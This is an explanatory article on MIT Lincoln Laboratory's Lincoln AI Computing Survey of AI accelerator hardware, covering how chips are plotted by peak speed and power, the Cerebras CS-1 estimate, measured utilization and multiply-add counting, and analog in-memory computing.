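# The Lincoln AI Computing Survey: MIT Lincoln Laboratory's record of AI accelerator hardware since 2018

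## What the survey is and how it plots a chip

The Lincoln AI Computing Survey, or LAICS (pronounced "lace"), tracks how fast AI hardware can calculate and how much electrical power it draws. A small team at the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center has run the survey since 2018. Albert Reuther leads the team, and the other members are Michael Jones, Peter Michaleas, Jeremy Kepner and Vijay Gadepally. In *Supercomputing researchers document evolution of AI hardware* (MIT News, October 6, 2026), Wahl (2026) reports Reuther's recollection that around 2018 researchers and companies were suddenly announcing many more AI chips, and the laboratory's government sponsors had started to ask about them. "That was motivation enough to start the survey," Reuther said. According to Wahl, the first paper covered 57 accelerators and the latest covers more than 120.

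Lincoln Laboratory is a research and development center in Lexington, Massachusetts, that MIT runs for the US government. It works mostly on defense. Its Supercomputing Center (LLSC) operates the high-performance computers that thousands of the laboratory's researchers share, according to the laboratory's own version of the article. The computers are in a data center in Holyoke, in western Massachusetts.

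In a 2021 note that accompanies the public data of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's survey, Reuther wrote that he had been tracking the field since the mid-2010s, before the survey began. Clock frequencies, core counts and power densities were then all reaching physical or economic limits. General-purpose processors were no longer getting much faster from one generation to the next, and he expected the next gains to come from hardware specialized for one kind of work. Neural networks were the first application to get such hardware in quantity. Reuther wrote that press reports and other surveys covered the venture funding and product announcements, but he could find only partial surveys of how fast the products were.

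Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues have published six papers at the IEEE High Performance Extreme Computing Conference, held each September: *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2019), *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2020), *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2021), *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022), *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (2023) and *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025). No paper appeared in 2024. The name LAICS dates from the 2023 paper, but the team now uses it for the whole series. According to notices in the papers, the Defense Department's research and engineering office funded the work through an Air Force contract, and the opinions are the authors' own.

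The rise from 57 to more than 120 understates the growth in commercial hardware. The 57 are labeled points on a chart in slides that Reuther and colleagues presented in September 2019. Only 50 of the labels are different, and one Intel FPGA (a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture) appears five times because several research groups had run different networks on it. The spreadsheet behind the chart has 72 rows; Reuther posts it with the later ones under the title *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*. The 2019 chart included five smartphone processors, a dozen FPGA results from the research literature and seven points for research chips, and the team later dropped nearly all of these. Without them the chart has 33 points. The main table of the 2025 paper has 127 rows, nearly all of them commercial products, so the growth in commercial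 hardware is closer to fourfold than twofold.

### Operations, number formats and form factors

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by stored values, called weights or parameters, and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, where every output depends on every input, needs a million multiplications and about as many additions. A multiplication followed by an addition is called a multiply-add, and most of a network's arithmetic consists of these. An accelerator is a processor designed to do this arithmetic faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose processor.

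Makers usually count a multiply-add as two operations and give speeds in billions (GOPS) or trillions (TOPS) of operations per second. Peak performance is the number of operations per second a device could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real programs run slower, sometimes much slower.

An accelerator may do training, inference or both. In training, a computer runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In inference, it runs the finished network on new input. A processor designed for training can usually do inference as well, but one designed for inference often can't do training. The survey focuses more on inference. Reuther and colleagues explained in 2021 that defense and national security applications "at the edge", meaning on drones, vehicles and sensors away from any data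 center, depend heavily on it.

Precision is the number format in which a device calculates. The 2019 slides by Reuther and colleagues cover the common ones. A 32-bit floating-point number (fp32) holds about seven decimal digits. The 16-bit version (fp16) holds about three and cannot go above 65,504. Google's 16-bit format (bf16) holds about two but keeps nearly the whole range of fp32. An 8-bit integer (int8) can hold only whole numbers from −128 to 127. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own data on more than 180 accelerators, points out that shorter formats need less storage and computation. AI developers have been moving toward them. Inference usually tolerates short formats better than training does.

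A device's peak performance can vary widely with the choice of number format. Reuther's spreadsheet for the 2020 paper lists the MLU100, a card from the Chinese company Cambricon, at 128,000 GOPS in int8 and 64,000 in fp16. It lists the processor card from the American startup Groq at 820,000 in int8 and 205,000 in fp16, a ratio of four. The listed power is the same in both formats, at 80 watts for the Cambricon card and 300 for Groq's.

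Form factor means whether the figures describe a bare chip, a card that plugs into a computer, or a complete system. A card's power includes its memory and other parts, and a system's power also includes the host processors, fans and everything else in the box. For example, the 2020 spreadsheet lists IBM's research chip TrueNorth twice at the same speed, 1,890 GOPS, once at 0.5 watts and once at the 44 watts that the surrounding system draws, which reduces its efficiency by a factor of 88.

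### From a published figure to a point

The team takes its numbers only from research papers, the technical trade press, and specifications and benchmarks that companies release. In 2019 Reuther and colleagues noted that there were ways to get information directly from companies, including startups that had not yet announced anything, but that they deliberately left it out until it became public. Reuther searches news and citations daily for new entries. The team needs figures for both speed and power to plot a device, and several well-known ones have had to wait because one or both were missing. In 2021 the startup SambaNova had released impressive benchmark results but nothing from which the team could estimate peak speed or power, and Centaur Technology had published its processor's peak speed but not its power.

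The survey plots each device's peak power in watts on the horizontal axis and its peak speed in GOPS on the vertical axis. The marker's shape shows the numerical precision. A label such as fp16.32 means that the device multiplies in 16 bits and adds in 32, a common arrangement because a long running sum in a short format loses digits. The marker's color shows the form factor, with blue for a chip, orange for a card, and green for a system. The marker is hollow if the device can only do inference and solid if it can also train.

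One example is the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) introduced in 2020 by NVIDIA, the leading supplier of AI hardware. Its row in the 2020 spreadsheet reads 312,000 GOPS, 400 watts, fp16.32, card. On the chart, it is a solid orange marker in the fp16.32 shape, at 400 watts on the horizontal axis and 312,000 GOPS on the vertical axis.

Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The devices draw from about a hundredth of a watt to more than 20,000 watts, and on a linear scale everything smaller than a server would be crowded into one corner.

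The logarithmic scale also makes efficiency easy to read. Write P for peak operations per second, W for peak watts and e for efficiency, the operations per second that a device delivers for each watt. Then P = e × W, and taking logarithms gives

log P = log W + log e

For a fixed e this is a straight line that rises one decade for every decade it moves to the right. Changing e shifts the line up or down, so devices of equal efficiency lie on the same diagonal, and the diagonals for different efficiencies are parallel. The 2019 chart has three of them, at 100 GOPS, 1 TOPS and 10 TOPS per watt. The 1 TOPS-per-watt line passes through 1,000 GOPS at 1 watt and 100,000 GOPS at 100 watts. The A100, at 0.78 TOPS per watt, falls just below it. Reuther's spreadsheet for the 2023 paper lists NVIDIA's next data center GPU, the H100, at a million GOPS and 700 watts, which is 1.4 TOPS per watt and puts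 it just above the line. Readers have to check the marker shapes before comparing the efficiency of two points, since an int8 device is plotted higher partly because of its shorter number format.

The team sometimes departs from its own rules. Amazon had not published a power figure for its Inferentia chip by 2020. Reuther and colleagues judged that 150 to 300 watts was likely, and the spreadsheet lists 200. Alibaba gave neither a peak speed for its Hanguang 800 card nor enough design detail to calculate one, so the team plotted the card's measured speed on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, instead.

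That substitution creates a second problem. The team converts images per second into operations per second by multiplying by the number of operations each image needs. The Hanguang entry is 314,000 GOPS, and the trade press reported nearly 80,000 images a second, so the conversion must have used about four billion operations per image. ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion multiply-adds per image, which chipmakers usually count as eight billion operations. By that count, the point should be about twice as high, though it would still be a measured speed plotted among peak speeds.

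Points can also move a great deal when the team finds a better source. The C2 card from Graphcore, a British company, was listed at 5,000 GOPS in the 2019 data, based on a result from a training run. The figure rose to 250,000 in 2020 and fell to 125,000 in 2023. Other changes correct plain mistakes. The 2020 spreadsheet lists a Japanese card, the Preferred Networks MN-3, at about half a millionth of one GOPS, which is too low by a factor of a trillion. The team corrected it to 524,000 in the 2023 version. A real strength of the project is that the team publishes its data with a reference for nearly every row, so anyone can find such errors. Because they do occur, it is worth looking up the row before relying on a single point.

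The survey's criteria for including devices have changed over the years. In 2020 the team dropped smartphone processors because using them in other products requires substantial re-engineering. It also dropped most FPGA results because other surveys cover them. It removed research chips from the chart in 2021. For the 2025 edition, Reuther and colleagues removed some devices that newer models from the same company had superseded and others that were no longer on sale. The chart therefore shows the current market but is a poor guide to how many products failed. The spreadsheets retain some older entries. For example, the first entry in the 2025 file is an FPGA card from Achronix that the paper's table omits.

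### Working out a peak: the Cerebras CS-1

When a company describes its hardware but gives no peak speed, the team can sometimes calculate one:

peak operations per second = multiply-add units × 2 × clock rate

The 2 comes from counting a multiply-add as two operations, and the formula assumes that every unit finishes one multiply-add in every clock cycle. The 2021 paper gives all the quantities needed to check the formula for Centaur's processor. Its array handles 4,096 int8 values at once and has a clock rate of 2.5 GHz, or 2.5 billion cycles per second. Multiplying 4,096 by 2 and by 2.5 billion gives 20.5 trillion operations per second, close to Centaur's stated peak of 20 TOPS.

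The CS-1 was a harder case. Its maker, the California company Cerebras, builds a processor out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut up into separate chips. In 2020 Cerebras had published neither the clock speed nor the precision nor the peak performance. Reuther and colleagues knew that the wafer held more than 400,000 cores and drew at most 20 kilowatts, and they had heard talk of a peak above one petaflop, which is a million GOPS. They assumed a clock of 2 GHz and one fp16 multiply-add per core per cycle:

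400,000 × 2 × 2 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 1.6 million GOPS

Dividing this by 20,000 watts gives 80 GOPS per watt, a little below the lowest of the three diagonals. The clock rate was a guess. At 1 GHz, the estimate would be 0.8 million GOPS and 40 GOPS per watt, and the point would be about a third of a decade lower on the chart.

The spreadsheet for the same paper has slightly different numbers, 1.64 million GOPS and 15,000 watts. The difference in speed hardly matters, but the lower power raises the efficiency to 109 GOPS per watt, which moves the point across the diagonal. The 2020 file also labels the CS-1 a chip. By 2023 the label had changed to "System", but the power was still listed as 15,000 watts.

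A better figure appeared about a month after the 2020 paper. Researchers from Cerebras and the US National Energy Technology Laboratory used a CS-1 to solve the kind of equations that arise in fluid dynamics. In *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor*, Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues (2020) reported 0.86 petaflops, which they put at about one third of the machine's peak. That implies a peak near 2.6 million GOPS. They also reported that the machine has about 380,000 cores, each of which can do up to eight 16-bit operations, or four multiply-adds, per cycle. Together, these figures imply a clock speed of roughly 0.85 GHz.

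| Basis for the CS-1 figure | Cores | Operations per core per cycle | Clock | Peak (million GOPS) | Power | GOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey paper, 2020 | 400,000 | 2 | 2 GHz (assumed) | 1.6 | 20 kW | 80 |
| Survey spreadsheet, 2020 | not given | not given | not given | 1.64 | 15 kW | 109 |
| Worked out from Rocki and colleagues | 380,000 | 8 | about 0.85 GHz | about 2.6 | 20 kW | about 130 |

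So the team's estimate was too low by a factor of about 1.6. It was that close partly by luck, because the team assumed more than twice the actual clock speed but only a quarter of the actual work per cycle, and the two errors partly cancelled. Had the team known about the eight operations and kept its guess of 2 GHz, the estimate would have been more than 6 million GOPS, which is even further off.

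The peak also depends on precision. According to Rocki and colleagues, a CS-1 core does two multiply-adds per cycle when it multiplies in 16 bits and adds in 32, and one when it works entirely in 32 bits. At the same clock, the machine's peak is about 1.3 million GOPS in the mixed mode and 0.65 million in 32 bits. The survey assumed one multiply-add per cycle, which is the 32-bit rate, but marked the point as fp16.

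The entry for the successor, the CS-2, seems to have been calculated the same way. The 2023 spreadsheet lists 3.4 million GOPS, which is exactly 850,000 cores times 2 times 2 GHz. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* reports that Cerebras has disclosed 7,500 trillion fp16 operations per second, or 7.5 million GOPS, with the same maximum power of 23,000 watts. The estimate here is low by a factor of 2.2.

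Errors of this size look small on a chart that covers more than six orders of magnitude in power. A factor of 2.2 is about a third of one order of magnitude, and the CS-2 would sit among the large data center machines either way. The estimates are good enough for sorting hardware into broad classes, but a buyer who used them to choose between two servers would choose wrong fairly often. Most points do not depend on a guessed clock rate, but the team also used one for Goya, an inference chip from Intel's subsidiary Habana. They estimated its peak performance from the size of its arithmetic array and a clock of 1.5 GHz, which is typical for its manufacturing process.

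Published peaks can also mislead. NVIDIA's DGX-A100 server contains eight A100s, each with a peak of 312,000 GOPS, for a total of about 2.5 million. The spreadsheets list the server at 5 million, so the chart shows it as about twice as fast as its eight cards combined. NVIDIA's figure for the server probably assumes a network in which half of the weights are zero, which lets the hardware skip half of the multiplications, while the figure for the single card does not.

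### Five groups, one machine at a time

The team draws ellipses around five regions of the chart and names each after its devices' main use. In the 2025 paper, Reuther and colleagues said they collect peak speed and peak power because these figures work best for sorting devices by application. The very low power group is for wake word detection, other speech processing and very small sensors. Embedded devices go into cameras, small drones and robots. The autonomous group is for driver assistance, self-driving vehicles and autonomous robots. The last two groups are for data centers, one covering chips and cards and the other complete systems.

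The table takes one device from each group, with figures from the 2020 spreadsheet.

| Group | Example | Precision | Form factor | Peak power (W) | Peak speed (GOPS) | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low power | Syntiant NDP101 | int4.8 | Chip | 0.01 | 200 | 20 |
| Embedded | Bitmain BM1880 | int8 | Chip | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Autonomous | Tesla Full Self-Driving Computer | int8 | System | 72 | 72,000 | 1.0 |
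| Data center chips and cards | NVIDIA A100 | fp16.32 | Card | 400 | 312,000 | 0.78 |
| Data center systems | NVIDIA DGX-2 | fp16.32 | System | 10,000 | 1,920,000 | 0.19 |

Power rises by a factor of a million from the top row to the bottom, and speed by a factor of about 10,000. Much of the difference in efficiency comes from precision and form factor, since the Syntiant entry is a bare chip that works with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, while the DGX-2 is a full sixteen-GPU server that can train networks as well as run them. In 2020 almost every device below 100 watts was for inference only, and the first three rows would have hollow markers.

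The boundaries between regions are loose and have moved. The 2019 chart had six regions, but the ones for smartphone processors and FPGAs disappeared when the team stopped plotting most of those devices. By 2021 several inference cards drew more than 100 watts. Reuther and colleagues took this as a sign that the power budget of autonomous vehicles and drones had risen above that level, and that makers intended the same cards for both vehicles and data centers.

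The largest system the survey plots is a single machine. The early papers define the limit as one motherboard and one memory space, and the 2025 paper includes only single instances of each accelerator. Companies train very large models on many accelerators connected by fast networks, but the chart includes neither the networks nor the combined machines. If a company links a thousand DGX servers into a training cluster, the chart still shows one green marker at the position of a single server. The single-machine limit already left gaps in 2021, when Google and SambaNova reported benchmark results only for groups of connected machines, so the team had no single-system peak to plot for either.

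## 2019 to 2021: advertised peak speed against measured speed

The first chart, from May 2019, showed that most recent designs drew between 10 and 300 watts. Reuther and colleagues explained that 300 watts was the most an accelerator card in a standard PCI slot could draw. Most devices fell below 1 TOPS per watt, though several inference processors and a few training processors exceeded it.

At least one point above the line did not belong there. The 2019 spreadsheet lists an Intel Arria FPGA at 283,000 GOPS and 85 watts. That is 3.3 TOPS per watt, the highest efficiency on the chart for anything that drew more than a watt. The team took the speed from a report that the FPGA ran GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, at 900 images per second. *convnet-burden* (Albanie, 2017), a list of network sizes that the team uses for such conversions, gives about two billion multiply-adds per image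 for GoogLeNet. The FPGA's speed would then be about 1,800 GOPS, or 3,600 if each multiply-add counts as two operations. Four other results for the same FPGA in the same spreadsheet range from 645 to 1,790 GOPS. The listed speed therefore looks about a hundred times too high, and it is still in the 2023 spreadsheet.

No device below 100 watts could train a network. Reuther and colleagues suggested this might be because buyers wanted low-power inference for phones, drones and cars but had little use for low-power training. They also suggested that a training chip under 100 watts might lose too much speed and accuracy.

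By June 2020 every region of the chart was denser, and many more devices had passed 1 TOPS per watt. Reuther and colleagues now gave a more technical reason for the 100-watt floor, saying that training needs floating-point arithmetic and that floating-point hardware uses more power. They noted one exception, a chip from the startup Cornami, but its speed was estimated from simulations. Cambricon's card looks like a second exception, because they described its fp16 speed as a training figure and its listed power had fallen from 110 watts in 2019 to 80 in 2020.

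The fastest system in the 2019 data, at 2.9 million GOPS, came from the startup Wave Computing, which folded in early 2020. Intel stopped developing its Nervana training chips, which were also on the first chart, in January 2020. In 2021 Reuther and colleagues reported that new announcements had slowed and that int8 had become the default format for inference, from embedded devices to data centers.

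In 2020 the team removed the phone processors and most FPGA results from its plots, for the reasons given earlier, but kept a few FPGA products that users can reprogram, such as Intel's Arria and Microsoft's Brainwave. It also began to list research chips separately from products. Universities and companies build research chips to show what is possible, often in the hope of attracting venture funding. In 2021 the team left out those that had never reached commercial production, including MIT's Eyeriss and the DianNao family from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The survey is mainly for people who need hardware for government and industrial sensors and data processing, and they can't buy a research chip.

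These removals also made the chart more consistent, because many of the discarded points were measured speeds rather than peak speeds. The phone figures came from a benchmark app, and the FPGA figures came from research groups that had each run a particular network. The 2019 chart plotted such measured speeds among advertised peaks, with markers that did not distinguish the two. For example, NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and drones, appeared at 12.8 watts and 580 GOPS, a speed measured on GoogLeNet. Its successor, Xavier, appeared at 30 watts and its peak speed of 10,000 GOPS. On the chart Xavier is about seven times as efficient, but part of that difference comes from comparing an advertised speed with a measured one.

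### The 2019 bench test

Of the first three papers, only the 2019 one includes hardware tests that the team ran itself. Reuther and colleagues chose two low-power devices that were already on sale, Google's Edge TPU and Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, which contains a Movidius X chip. They chose low-power devices because the Defense Department often needs inference where there is little space or power. For comparison, they used the Intel Core i9-9900K desktop processor in the computer that hosted both devices.

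The task was to find objects in photographs. The Edge TPU ran version 1 of MobileNet, a compact image network, while the Compute Stick and the i9 ran version 2. Both versions included SSD, a method for locating several objects in one picture. The software for the two small devices accepted only one image at a time and reloaded the whole network onto the device for every image. The team measured the power of these two devices with a USB multimeter. It ran the test on the i9 twice, once with SSE4 vector instructions and once with AVX2.

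| Device | MobileNet version | Time to load the network (s) | Time per image (ms) | Measured speed (GOPS) | Reported speed (GOPS) | Measured power (W) | Reported power (W) | Measured GOPS per watt | Reported GOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge TPU | 1 | 3.66 | 27.4 | 47.4 | 58.5 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 55.8 | 29.3 |
| Compute Stick 2 | 2 | 5.32 | 96.4 | 8.29 | 160 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 6.14 | 80.0 |
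| i9 with SSE4 | 2 | 0.36 | 19.6 | 38.4 | – | – | 205 | – | – |
| i9 with AVX2 | 2 | 0.36 | 20.8 | 40.9 | – | – | 205 | – | – |

The Edge TPU reached 81% of its reported speed on less than half of its reported power, so its measured efficiency was nearly twice the reported figure. The Compute Stick reached 5% of its reported speed, and its measured efficiency was one-thirteenth of the reported figure.

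The different networks distort this comparison. Multiplying speed by time per image gives the number of operations that the team assigned to each image:

Edge TPU: 47.4 billion × 0.0274 = 1.3 billion

Compute Stick: 8.29 billion × 0.0964 = 0.8 billion

The Edge TPU was 5.7 times as fast as the Compute Stick in GOPS but only 3.5 times as fast in images per second, because it was credited with about 60% more arithmetic per image. It even beat the i9 in GOPS while taking longer to process each image. The team did not report how accurately the two networks found objects, so it is unclear whether the extra arithmetic improved accuracy.

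The i9 rows probably contain an error. With the printed values, the same multiplication gives 0.75 and 0.85 billion operations per image for what should be the same network. Swapping the two times gives 0.80 billion in both rows, the same as for the Compute Stick.

The measured speeds also leave out the time spent loading the network. With loading included, an image took about 3.7 seconds on the Edge TPU, 5.4 on the Compute Stick and less than 0.4 on the i9 desktop processor. Leaving out the loading time is reasonable, because a working camera or drone would load its network once and keep it. Reuther and colleagues attributed the reloading to these being development products, and they expected higher speeds from submitting several images together. But the reloading casts some doubt on the power figures, because the two small devices spent only 1 or 2% of each cycle on inference. The paper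 does not specify when the team read the multimeter. If the readings were averages over the whole cycle, they mostly measure the power used during loading.

A bigger problem is that the "reported" speeds were not peaks. *Edge TPU performance benchmarks*, from Google's Coral brand, gives the chip's peak as 4 TOPS, or 4,000 GOPS. The survey's 2019 spreadsheet lists the Movidius X at 1,000 GOPS. Dividing the reported speeds in the table by the operations per image gives round numbers, 45 images per second for the Edge TPU and 200 for the Compute Stick, so the reported speeds were probably published frame rates that the team had converted to GOPS.

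The Edge TPU ran at 1.2% of its specified peak arithmetic speed and the Compute Stick at 0.8%, although the Edge TPU had seemed to live up to its maker's figure and the Compute Stick to fall far short. The survey also raised the peak it listed for the Edge TPU from 58.5 GOPS in the 2019 data to 4,000 GOPS in the 2023 spreadsheet, a 68-fold increase.

The test setup may explain some of the shortfall. Coral reports 6.5 milliseconds per image for MobileNet version 1 with SSD on an Edge TPU attached to a desktop computer, while the team measured 27.4. Coral used images 224 pixels square. If the team used the common size of 300, its images had 1.8 times as many pixels, which would raise Coral's time to about 12 milliseconds, still less than half the team's. Coral notes that the host processor and the USB connection affect speed, and the team's host was running a virtual machine.

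The team planned to test NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier next and to keep adding devices. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 paper reports any such tests, and in 2021 the team used measurements published by others instead.

### How much of the peak do accelerators use?

By 2021, many more measurements had been published. A large share came from MLPerf, a set of standard tests that more than 30 organizations helped to design. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules, which fix the networks, the images and the minimum accuracy so that companies can't gain speed by running something easier. In the first round, companies submitted more than 600 results, and 595 passed the auditors' tests.

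Reuther and colleagues used such results to estimate utilization, the share of a device's peak that it reaches on a real network. They looked only at inference, and at images per second rather than the delay for a single image, because in their experience defense sensors deliver images in a steady stream. The calculation is

utilization = images per second × operations per image ÷ peak operations per second

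Groq had reported 21,700 images per second on ResNet-50, a model many makers use for their speed claims. The team took the number of operations per image from Albanie's list, which gives 4 billion for ResNet-50. Multiplying the two gives 86.8 trillion operations per second (TOPS). The card's listed int8 peak is 820 TOPS, so the reported speed is about 11% of the peak.

Other devices had very different results. Habana's Goya processed 15,433 images per second, which is 61.7 TOPS, or 62% of its listed peak of 100 TOPS. NVIDIA's A100 was the fastest in the table at 38,010 images per second and reached 24% of its listed peak. Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 had the lowest utilization, at 8%.

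Reuther and colleagues were fairly encouraged, writing that almost all of the accelerators exceeded 20% of their peak, whereas programs for dense arithmetic often struggle to reach 10% of a processor's peak. "Almost all" is generous, since 14 of the 20 rows are above 20%, one is exactly at 20% and five are below. The team expected better data layouts and scheduling of data transfers to raise the low percentages. Arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data from memory, and this limit matters far more for language models.

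They also found no correlation between utilization and the type of technology, the precision or the application. The table supports the finding about technology reasonably well. Utilization ranges from 8% to 62% for dataflow processors, in which software lays out the computation and data movement in advance, and from 13% to 56% for GPUs. The table is a weak test of precision because 16 of its 20 rows are int8. Three of the other four are Google's TPUs, for which the team used Google's own averages over the eight models it ran most. In those rows, the effect of the number format can't be separated from the effects of the maker or the workload. The paper gives no statistical test, and twenty rows from a mixture of sources would have been too few for a strong one.

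For someone choosing hardware, the images per second are more informative than the percentages. Groq's listed peak is about 30% higher than the one the team used for the A100, but the A100 processed 75% more images per second. Tenstorrent's card, with a peak of 368 TOPS, was slightly faster than Groq's, with a peak of 820 TOPS. Peaks are a much better guide to measured speed when they differ more widely. NVIDIA's small Jetson Xavier NX has a peak of 21 TOPS and processed 1,165 images per second. The A100's peak is about 30 times as high, and it processed about 33 times as many images per second.

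The 2021 table compares speeds but not power. MLPerf, a standard benchmark, first included power in its 2021 round, and it measured whole systems rather than individual cards. AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* mentions a server with five Qualcomm cards that averaged 598 watts. The survey lists the card at 75 watts, so the five cards would account for at most 375 watts and the rest of the server for more than 220.

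### Counting each multiply-add twice

Most of the utilization percentages in the table are about half of what they should be because multiply-adds were counted inconsistently. Albanie states that in his list "Fused multiply-adds are counted as single operations," but makers usually count each one as two in their peak speeds. Reuther and colleagues cautioned that their figures were approximate because of Albanie's counting, but they did not adjust the peaks to match.

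The operation counts support this. Reddi and colleagues put ResNet-50 at 8.2 billion operations per image, about twice Albanie's 4 billion. The same thing seems to have happened in the 2019 bench test. The team's figure for MobileNet version 1 with SSD works out to 1.3 billion operations, while Reddi and colleagues give 2.47 billion. Doubling the measured speeds in that test would still leave both devices below 3% of their specified peaks.

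The makers' specifications are also evidence that peak figures count each multiply-add as two operations. According to the 2020 paper by Reuther and colleagues, Tesla's self-driving computer has two arrays of 96 by 96 multiply-add units, or 18,432 in all. Its listed peak of 72 TOPS is therefore 3.9 billion operations per unit per second. If each multiply-add counted as one operation, the clock would have to run at 3.9 GHz, which is implausibly fast for such a chip. If it counted as two, the clock would run at about 2 GHz. Groq's processor has a little over 400,000 units and a peak of 820 TOPS, which is about 2 billion operations per unit per second, or two per cycle at 1 GHz.

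The next table repeats the calculation with 8.2 billion operations per image. The 2021 paper does not print the peak speeds it used, so those for the A100 and V100 are calculated from its percentages, and the others are from the 2023 spreadsheet.

| Accelerator | Images per second | Peak (TOPS) | Utilization, 2021 paper | Utilization, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 38,010 | about 630 | 24% | 49% |
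| Tenstorrent | 22,431 | 368 | 24% | 50% |
| Groq | 21,700 | 820 | 11% | 22% |
| Habana Goya | 15,433 | 100 | 62% | 127% |
| Cambricon MLU100 | 10,000 | 128 | 31% | 64% |
| NVIDIA V100 | 7,907 | about 56 | 56% | 115% |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | 7,807 | 400 | 8% | 16% |
| NVIDIA T4 | 4,292 | 131 | 13% | 27% |

The recount strengthens the paper's general claim. Excluding Google's chips, which the conversion does not affect, only Qualcomm's stays below 20%. The team's finding that the type of technology makes no clear difference also holds, since nearly all the rows roughly double. But Google's TPUs, at 20% to 51%, no longer look especially well used compared with the others.

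Two rows in the table are now impossible. Goya can't have run at 127% of its peak, so either the speed is too high or the peak is too low. The peak is more likely to be wrong, because it is the team's own estimate and not Habana's figure. If that estimate also counted each multiply-add as one operation, the peak would be 200 TOPS by the makers' way of counting. The original 62% would then be about right, and Goya's point on the chart would be at half the correct height.

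The V100's 115% probably has a different cause. The 2021 table labels the run as int8 and implies a peak of about 56 TOPS, but the spreadsheet lists the card at 125 TOPS in fp16, which would make the utilization 52%. Most likely, the run used fp16 and the team divided by the wrong peak. The result for Kalray's Coolidge, a processor with 80 cores, is also suspicious. Its utilization goes from 50% to 100% on GoogLeNet, although Albanie rounds that network's size to the nearest billion, so the true figure could be from 75% to 125%.

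Utilization also depends on which measurement the team used. For NVIDIA's T4, it used 4,292 images per second, from a hardware review site. In MLPerf, NVIDIA reported 5,622 for a 70-watt card of the same generation, probably a T4, when all the images were available from the start. Using that figure would raise the recounted utilization from 27% to 35%. The card processed 5,193 images per second when requests arrived at random and it had to answer 99% of them within 15 milliseconds.

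Qualcomm's low figure may belong to a different product. The Cloud AI 100 is a family of products, and Qualcomm (2021) reported that the company also entered small modules called DM.2 and DM.2e in the same MLPerf round. The post quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who found that the A100 "roughly doubles" Qualcomm's speed chip for chip, but in the survey's table the A100 is almost five times as fast. Qualcomm (2022) lists results from the following year's round, in which single modules of 15 to 20 watts processed about 5,800 to 9,800 images per second. The survey's figure of 7,807 is in the middle of that range.

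The 400-TOPS peak belongs to the 75-watt card. In a separate post about edge devices, Qualcomm (2022) describes products whose accelerators have peaks of 70 or 200 TOPS. Against those peaks, 7,807 images per second would mean a utilization of 91% or 32% instead of 16%. *Nvidia Orin Appears in MLPerf* (Gwennap) reports 23,808 images per second for the full card at 75 watts in 2022, which is 49% of its peak, the same as the recounted figure for the A100.

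## 2020 onward: analog, brain-inspired and optical chips

All but one of the devices in the 2021 utilization table do their arithmetic with digital circuits. The exception is the M1108, from the American company Mythic, which multiplies with electric currents and has its precision listed as "analog". Reuther and colleagues had begun covering such alternatives in detail in their 2020 paper, which describes chips that compute inside flash memory, neuromorphic chips that imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells, and planned processors that use light. The 2025 table still labels only five of its 127 rows analog and none neuromorphic or optical.

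### Multiplying with currents

Digital chips spend a lot of energy fetching weights from memory. According to All About Circuits, moving data in and out of memory uses more power than anything else on a chip. Analog in-memory computing avoids most of that movement by multiplying in the same cells that store the weights.

Mythic uses flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. *Mythic Multiplies in a Flash* (Microprocessor Report, 2018) describes how the chip computes with it. Each cell's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, is set to represent one weight, and the input is applied as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell equals conductance times voltage, so it represents the product of weight and input. Cells in the same column share a wire, where their currents add up.

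Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and 5 and receives inputs of 3 and 1. The correct answer is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. Let one unit of weight be a conductance of 1 microsiemens (µS) and one unit of input be 0.1 volts. Then

first cell: 2 µS × 0.3 V = 0.6 µA

second cell: 5 µS × 0.1 V = 0.5 µA

shared wire: 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 µA

Each 0.1 microamp (µA) stands for one unit, so the current in the wire represents 11. The two multiplications and the addition happen at once. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a negative weight with a second cell and subtract its current.

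The weakness is that a current is never exact. If the first cell drifts from 2 to 2.2 µS, the total becomes 1.16 µA, which rounds to 12 instead of 11. Temperature, aging and small manufacturing differences cause such shifts, and the circuits add random noise. Errors accumulate in a long column. If each of 1,024 cells adds an independent random error of 0.2 units, the typical error in the sum is 0.2 × √1,024, or 6.4 units. Neural networks tolerate some error, which is also why they work in short number formats, but analog errors can vary between chips and change over time.

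Analog chips also need converters because the rest of the system is digital. One set turns numbers into voltages, and another turns the summed currents back into numbers. Converters take up space and use energy, and more precise ones need more of both. An exact sum of 1,024 products of 8-bit numbers can need 26 bits, while an 8-bit converter distinguishes only 256 levels.

The method is therefore worthwhile only if each conversion covers many multiplications. IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, the announcement of a talk by Mythic's technology chief, Dave Fick, lists 79.69 million 8-bit weights and 19,456 output converters for the company's M1076 chip, or 4,096 weights per converter. These numbers divide evenly into 76 blocks, each with 256 converters and 1,024 × 1,024 weights. If each block is a square array, each conversion covers 1,024 multiply-adds, and each converter serves four columns in turn.

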